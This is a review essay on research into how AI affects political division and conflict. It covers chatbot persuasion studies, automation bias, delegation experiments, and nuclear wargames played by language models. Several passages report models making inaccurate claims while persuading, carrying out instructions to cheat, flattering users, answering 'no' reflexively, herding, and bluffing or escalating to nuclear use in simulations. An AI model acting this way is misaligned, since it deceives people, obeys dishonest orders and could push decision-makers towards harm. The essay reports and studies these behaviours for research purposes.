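Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Models told to use information were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than one point, although many people fear this kind of targeting most.

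The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more convincing. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones.

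In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

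Persuasive chatbots can reduce polarisation or increase it, depending on which way they move people. Suppose that a policy's supporters rate it 80 out of 100 on average and its opponents rate it 20, a gap of 60 points. A chatbot that moves the opponents up by 10 points narrows the gap to 50. If each side instead uses an equally persuasive chatbot that moves its own members 10 points further from the other side, the gap widens to 80. Lin's chatbots moved voters towards the candidate they opposed, so their effect was closer to the first case.

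The second case may be nearer to how a political movement would use AI, and some evidence suggests it could work. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another, compared with people who chatted about something neutral. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

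Leaders who want a conflict depend more on supporters acting than on opponents changing their minds, so this result matters more here than the larger studies of opinion. But signing a petition takes almost no effort. Chatbots had a weaker effect on a task that took some effort, clicking a screen to raise money, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded.

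### Persuasion outside a paid survey

All these chatbot experiments paid people to take part in a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who didn't have to discuss politics. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

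The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The secret instructions failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to use them. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. The subject never came up for four in ten users, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the comparison group did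 and were less willing to keep using it.

Weak models probably don't explain the result. One of the two models was from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had found that family more persuasive than its main rivals. Both models also changed opinions a great deal in a separate test with a single conversation. A determined company could still change opinions more than Velez and colleagues did, by training a model to persuade or by pushing many issues in the same direction, but it would also be easier to catch. Their experiment is the best evidence so far that survey experiments overstate how much chatbots change opinions in ordinary life, though it covers only one subject, and few people feel strongly about it.

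### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is a major source of hope that AI might reduce division. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to it about something else. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The first experiment's effect was undiminished two months later. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs, and that evidence would barely affect them.

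Science has since issued an expression of concern about the paper because the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, reducing the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. The average fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

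A better reason for confidence is that *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replicated the result in two more experiments with 2,193 people. In one, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. The other experiment removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell about as much when people knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, or when the AI presented the exchange as a debate. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect, from 10.9 points to 3.8. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) applied the method to beliefs that bear directly on hostility towards a group.

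The same ability works in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for it or against it. Belief changed by the following number of points:

| Model | Participants | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
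| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.0 | +4.6 |

GPT-4o's normal safeguards made almost no difference, but adding one sentence about accuracy to its instructions cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and barely reduced the useful one. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Neither protection would stop someone who runs their own model and writes its instructions. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but few people would get such a correction outside an experiment.

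### Mediators and mixed networks

In a study published in Science in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used a language model as a mediator to find positions that divided groups could accept. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. The model drafted a joint statement from the members' opinions and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead, and their opinions moved closer together. However, people who agree to take part in such a discussion are probably more open to compromise than those who refuse.

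Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied what happens when AI systems are simply members of a group. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would be most likely to accept and rewrote it. One network contained only people, another an equal mix of people and copies of the Grok model, and the rest only copies of Grok. If z is 1 for a statement that supports the claim, −1 for one that rejects it and 0 for a neutral one, then

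polarisation = average of (z − network average)²

The polarisation score is 0 for complete agreement and 1 for an even split. A network that begins with 14 statements on one side and 11 on the other starts at 0.99. After eight rounds, the score was 0.45 in the human network, 0.36 on average in the AI networks and 0.20 in the mixed network.

This is very weak evidence that AI calms disputes. Gaubert and colleagues ran the AI network 21 times but the human and mixed networks only once each. Judging by the margin of error for the AI networks, single runs varied by about 0.3, so chance could easily have produced the difference of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks. The researchers also told participants to look for agreement. AI networks told to express their own opinions finished at 0.57 instead of 0.36.

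Agreement is not always a good sign, because participants may be copying one another. This could explain why the statements rejecting the claim disappeared altogether in the mixed network. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of AI agents recommend songs while showing them how many recommendations each song already had. On average, the agents' choices moved several times further from their independent judgements than people's had in a similar earlier experiment. Choosing songs is very different from forming political views, but if agents follow a crowd this readily, a network of them might settle on a hostile view as easily as on a moderate one.

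### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from the goals people give these systems. GPT-4o could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points, and the browser extension on X could warm or cool feelings towards the other party. The average effect of AI on division therefore depends on what operators and users want, so a larger experiment would not find a single fixed value.

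So it matters who controls the system. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of what a company could do by changing a chatbot's instructions. People quickly noticed Grok's behaviour because it was so obvious, and outsiders can check for subtler changes by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. They can't do this with a model that a political group runs privately. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small, freely available model could be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one when another model picked its most persuasive replies.

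The third difference is whether people encounter the system by choice. Users of X do not choose each post in their feed, and in the hostile-posts experiment about a third of the posts they saw concerned politics or social issues. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. Feeds therefore expose people to political messages much more often than chatbots do, although each message is weaker.

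Letting people choose their chatbot could also make division worse. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, participants found the AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger when it argued for a theory they half believed than when it argued against one. If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, each side might choose its own, as in the example where the gap widened to 80 points. The large persuasion studies cannot test this, because the researchers decided which side the chatbot would take.

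### From a few points to violence

None of these experiments measured violence. The closest measures were a petition, a small donation and a rating of the other party. People can intensely dislike the other party without ever hurting anyone, and Jan Voelkel's experiments showed that reducing this dislike does not necessarily reduce support for political violence.

A small average effect might still matter if it reached the most hostile people. Suppose that hostility in a country of 100 million adults follows a bell curve, and that only the 100 most hostile people would commit political violence. If AI made everyone more hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for most people to notice, about 160 people would be hostile enough to commit it. This assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount and that hostility alone decides who becomes violent. The experiments support neither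 assumption, and they have far too few participants to study people that rare.

Even 60 more attackers would not amount to a civil war, which usually needs leaders, weapons and organisations. AI might help with recruitment, as the petition results suggest, but nobody has shown that it can persuade people to take serious risks. Most participants lived in the United States or Britain, and none of the experiments took place in a partial democracy with hostile factions, where a few points of extra hostility might have much worse effects.

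## Experiments on people who delegate decisions to AI

AI can affect a conflict without changing anyone's political views if it advises decision-makers. Armed forces already use decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations. The United States reportedly used one in its war against Iran to get information about targets to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*).

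AI amplifies a human failure when a person using it makes a larger error than they would alone, in the same direction. Suppose a rival has 100 tanks near a border and an officer estimates 120. If AI advice raises the estimate to 140, it has amplified the officer's error. If it lowers the estimate to 105, it has corrected most of the error. If it lowers the estimate to 60, the officer has followed bad advice and made a larger error, but the AI has not amplified the original one, because the new error is an underestimate.

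When the final estimate is a weighted average of the two opinions,

joint error = w × person's error + (1 − w) × machine's error

Here w is the weight people give their own opinion. With equal weights, the officer reaches 140 if the machine's estimate is 160, and 105 if it is 90. A single piece of advice therefore amplifies an error only if the machine errs in the same direction as the person and by more. To apply this test, researchers also have to measure how people judge without the machine.

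### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even where it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme that separates these mistakes from good decisions:

| First answer | Machine's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
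|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Good decision | Relies too much on the machine |
| Wrong | Right | Relies too little on the machine | Good decision |

The scheme leaves out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. People can also show automation bias by failing to act because the machine gave no alarm.

A more accurate machine does not always lead to better decisions. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who check a good machine rarely find anything wrong, so they have less reason to keep checking. The share of wrong final decisions is roughly

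machine's error rate × share of its errors that people miss

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and the people checking it miss a fifth of its errors. Then 2% of final decisions are wrong. If engineers halve the machine's error rate but people check less carefully and miss three-fifths of the errors, 3% of final decisions are wrong. A machine that is wrong only 1% of the time would do better than either, even if nobody checked it. But nobody would catch its errors, which is a serious weakness where one mistake could start a war.

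People also check less carefully when a correction takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Americans checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error, and they accepted more wrong figures as a result. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. Requiring a human to approve every AI recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard if objecting takes much more work than approving.

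### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds.

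After each answer, most participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of a change was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who did well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

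But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was right. The most knowledgeable participants followed the AI even less often than the least knowledgeable, which could mean good judgement or algorithm aversion. Some evidence supports good judgement. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

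Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice from an AI or a human | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of answers analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
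| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of answers analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row comes from the study's summary statistics. The study's text gives lower rates, 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for cadets, but in both sets of figures the cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, the public had an estimated 18.2% chance of following it and cadets had an 8.3% chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

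The cadets were also better calibrated, meaning that their trust depended more on the evidence about the adviser. On the lower set of figures, they changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public changed between 11% and 12% of theirs in both cases.

The last row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592 answers from the public, about as many as expected if they included every answer given after AI advice in the five easier rounds. In that case, many people must have agreed with the AI before seeing its advice, and those who were right from the start would count as rejecting good advice because they didn't switch.

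Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage. This is plausible, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public. Timing could also have contributed, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public's practice score was also barely better than a coin toss, so many of them may have been guessing and had little reason to prefer their own answers.

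The cadets were students who had never commanded troops, and they earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. They faced no enemy fire, had no tired crew and had no superior demanding an answer. Under real pressure, people can accept wrong advice from a machine or reject correct advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct computer identification and shot down an airliner. The experiment also could not measure what people do when a machine fails to raise an alarm. It shows that wrong advice leads some people to change right answers, but not whether AI amplifies an existing bias, such as a tendency to mistake friendly aircraft for enemies.

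### How a small bias can grow

Glickman and Sharot (2024) came much closer to testing amplification in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

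The researchers then trained an AI on the 5,000 answers and showed its judgements to 50 new people. In each round, they answered first, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The table gives their first answers, so the change is in how they judged the faces before seeing the AI's answer in that round.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" (correct share: 50%) |
|---|---|
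| The first 50 people | 53.1% |
| The AI that learned from them | 65.3% |
| New people before they met the AI | 49.9% |
| The same people, average while working with the AI | 56.3% |
| The same people, last 50 of 300 rounds | 61.4% |

The AI amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. Only 63% of the first group's answers were correct, so the faces were a poor guide to which answer a person would give. In the extreme case, the answers would have nothing to do with the faces, but 53% of them would still be "more sad". A system that answered "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match people's answers in 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of cases, while one that always answered "more sad" would match them in 53%. Training rewards matches, so it would favour the system that always answers "more sad".

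Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the AI on random answers with the same small bias. The AI then judged every group to be more sad. When they trained it on correct answers and changed only 3% of them, its bias stayed at 3%.

Users had some reason to trust the biased AI, because it was right about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people it had learned from. But its errors were much more skewed in one direction than theirs. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the AI without noticing this bias.

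The bias did not grow when people took the AI's place. A second set of participants studied the first set's answers and judged 54.8% of new groups as more sad, which was not significantly more than the first set had. A third set then saw the second set's answers and did not become noticeably more biased. People changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them but only 11% of the time when another person did. When the researchers presented the AI as a human, users still became more biased, but less so.

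This experiment passes the test for amplification, since users ended up further from the truth than people working alone, and in the same direction. But the researchers ran the loop only once, without training a second AI on the new users' answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. The new users had lost their initial bias through practice before the AI revived it.

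Von Felten and colleagues found a similar effect with another bias, base-rate neglect, which is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging whether it has happened. Their 46 participants decided, with advice from an AI, whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Advice from a version trained on data with too many dengue cases made the participants' base-rate neglect worse, while advice from a version trained on balanced data could reduce it. The sample is small, but the bias is relevant to war because real attacks are much rarer than things that look like attacks. If engineers trained a warning system on exercises in which half the alarms were real, its advice could encourage officers to expect attacks too often.

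### Giving a machine dishonest orders

People may also use a machine to do things that they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments, which *Nature* published. In the simplest, Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. How many stayed honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

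| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| Choosing example data for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. People who have to write "if the roll is 1, report 6" cannot avoid seeing that they are lying, whereas people who turn a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The result also fits the definition of amplification, because people gave in to the temptation to cheat far more often with the machine than without it.

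The dial may exaggerate the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. A person who chose at random would have looked dishonest six times in seven. The fall in honesty from 95% to 75% is harder to dismiss, since people in that group had to spell out every lie.

Other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for either a person or a language model. In the die game, they were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. In a similar game about paying tax, they told machines to declare slightly less of their income on average (83%) than they told people to declare (85%).

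The bigger difference was in obedience. People carried out about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by obeying. The four language models carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A general reminder about honesty often had little effect. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions worked best, but someone would have to write a new ban for every kind of task.

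Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer depend on people. The obedience results suggest that AI could weaken this protection. But the orders in the experiments involved only a few cents, and models have stronger safeguards against requests for serious harm than against misreporting a die roll. The four models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. Newer models might refuse more often, though a government that wanted obedience could train its own model to obey.

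Delegation may also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it did so in a game where players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a shared loss. This may be because people who instruct a machine in advance have to settle on a plan and cannot abandon it in anger. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated others about equally well whether those others had chosen to let a language model decide for them (a prosocial behaviour score of 0.53) or the model had taken over at random (0.55). Delegation seems to make it easier to cheat for private gain, but it may help people cooperate when they would all lose by failing.

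### Advice on moral choices

People often judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with language models on realistic moral dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Both biases probably come from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

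404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may contradict itself by answering "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call to help and when you ask whether to stay on it.

A preference for doing nothing might make a model less likely to recommend starting a war, but a preference for answering "no" would not reliably do so. The same model could answer "no" to both "Should we attack?" and "Should we hold our fire?", so its advice would depend on how an official phrased the question. Simulated nuclear crises test models' recommendations more directly.

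Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Their result casts doubt on any precise measurement of a model's moral views, including the size of its omission bias. However, it makes the inconsistency more credible, since both studies found that wording affects the answer.

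Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models can have a stronger bias than people, but a person using a model might still do better than a person alone. Someone who noticed that a model's two answers contradicted each other could ignore both.

Flattery amplifies error more directly, because a model that agrees with its users reinforces their mistakes. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers from AI could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with another person, and more trusting of the AI. A leader in a dispute with another country might react the same way, but the study concerned personal quarrels, and governments have other advisers.

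### Errors that many systems share

A cautious government might ask several AI systems for advice and act only if most of them agreed. Suppose each of three systems is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%. The copies would agree every time, which could make officials more confident without making the advice better.

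Even AI systems that start with different opinions may make the same mistake if they can see one another's choices. In the October 2026 experiment on song recommendations, Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models with a total of 168,480 AI agents. Each agent read the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some populations did not see earlier recommendations, while others saw how many each song already had, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most popular first.

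The researchers compared the results with those of a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. When songs appeared in random order with their download totals, the agents' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent judgements as people's choices had. When the most popular songs came first, they moved about four times as far. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents working alone did.

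People were also better at recovering from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 human groups that could see earlier choices, later downloads followed the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones had. The AI populations showed no consistent improvement, and their average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The AI populations might have recovered in a longer experiment, but the human groups had begun to recover by the end of theirs.

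The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics. Each AI population also consisted of copies of a single model, which may make herding worse than in a mixed group. More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human result when popular songs appeared first, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as people had.

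Song recommendations also have no correct answer, so agents that followed one another were not necessarily wrong. In an intelligence agency, however, the same behaviour could spread an error. If one agent mislabelled a military exercise as preparation for an attack, and others treated its label as evidence, a commander might receive 20 reports that all came from the same mistake. The commander could reduce this danger by having each agent report before it sees the others' conclusions.

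### When advice corrects human error

The process by which people pick up an algorithm's errors can also make them more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an algorithm that was always right. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so the improvement came from better judgement rather than copying. In a follow-up with more practice, the error fell by 3.6 points.

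An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. On a common scale, the good and bad algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the good one had influenced them more. They therefore could not rely on their own sense of being influenced to notice when something was wrong.

These results are consistent with one another because people tend to move towards the machine's answer, so they improve if it is more accurate than they are and get worse if it has a stronger form of their own bias. An adviser that makes different mistakes from theirs can be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes. In the tank example, a machine that underestimated by 30 would be less accurate than the officer, but giving the two estimates equal weight would change the officer's error from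 +20 to −5.

Training can help people decide when to follow a machine, as the West Point results suggest, but only if they have good evidence about its reliability. Air forces can test an aircraft identification system on thousands of known aircraft and tell its users how often it fails. Nobody can run such a test on a system that predicts nuclear attacks, because no country with a warning system has ever suffered a nuclear attack. Engineers have to use exercises, simulations and analysts' opinions instead. If the analysts often disagree and lean slightly towards expecting an attack, their opinions have the same two features that made the AI exaggerate how sad the faces were.

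## Simulated crises that put AI in the place of leaders

No government has put an AI system in charge during a nuclear crisis, so researchers simulate crises and let AI make the leaders' decisions. These simulations are wargames, exercises in which players act as governments or armies and decide what to do as events unfold. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, so the results are mainly relevant to the advice AI might give leaders.

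J. R. Emery's 2021 history of wargaming at RAND found that in the 1950s, long before language models, games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested reason is that the computer models left out consequences of war that are hard to quantify, such as guilt and grief.

### Eight countries run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which eight copies of the same language model each controlled an invented country. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy read a summary of events, wrote its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers tested five models and ran ten games for each combination of model and starting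 point.

The researchers scored each action for escalation without showing the models the scores. Peace talks counted −2, posturing 4, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. In every set of games the average score was higher at the end than at the start, although most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest increase was GPT-3.5's, from about 10 to 26 in the games that began peacefully. All five models also built up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed.

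GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and nuclear attacks made up only 0.1–0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% of actions by GPT-4-Base, which had not had the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." Companies do not normally sell models without this training, but people can remove much of the safety training from a model they run themselves.

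Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. But their own game had no human players, so the comparison depends on other games with different rules.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated the peaceful version of the game with a small model from the French company Mistral. First they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to almost 0. This reduced the average escalation score from 6.4 to 3.3. In a separate test, they kept the original temperature and added fewer than 50 words telling each country to think about de-escalation before acting. This reduced the score to 2.8 and eliminated nuclear attacks.

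Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if adding 50 words can make a model less aggressive, adding different words could probably make it more aggressive. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. The temperature result suggests that rare, extreme choices account for part of the average, because a low temperature suppresses unlikely answers and one nuclear attack scores as much as 15 acts of posturing.

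### Where models matched the experts

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams to play a wargame. Each team advised the US president during a standoff between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the team set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommended what to do next. Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves, none of them nuclear. Three OpenAI models then played the same game by simulating whole teams of advisers.

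For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed moderate differences.

All three models were more likely than the experts to order the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, so the differences did not all point towards war. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets automatically, and after the misfire all three models were keener to raise arms production. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese boats.

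The experts argued with one another, but the simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". The recommendations did not change significantly when the researchers described all the advisers on a team as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths. A general would learn little from these models about how a particular foreign government would behave.

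The closest this study comes to showing that models escalate more than people is in how the teams reacted to the misfire:

| Player | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive second move after a calming first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Models that began by calming the crisis were more likely than experts to turn aggressive afterwards, though for GPT-4 the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

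### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a longer game with nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two rival superpowers, which were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

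On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

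Separating signals from actions showed when the models bluffed. At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals in about three-quarters of its turns, and Gemini's did in half.

Payne also added accidents to the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just a warning, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an option up to three steps more forceful. The program disclosed the accident to the model whose choice it had replaced, but showed the opponent only the resulting action.

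The table shows how often each model reached each level, out of 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two):

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat to destroy cities (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

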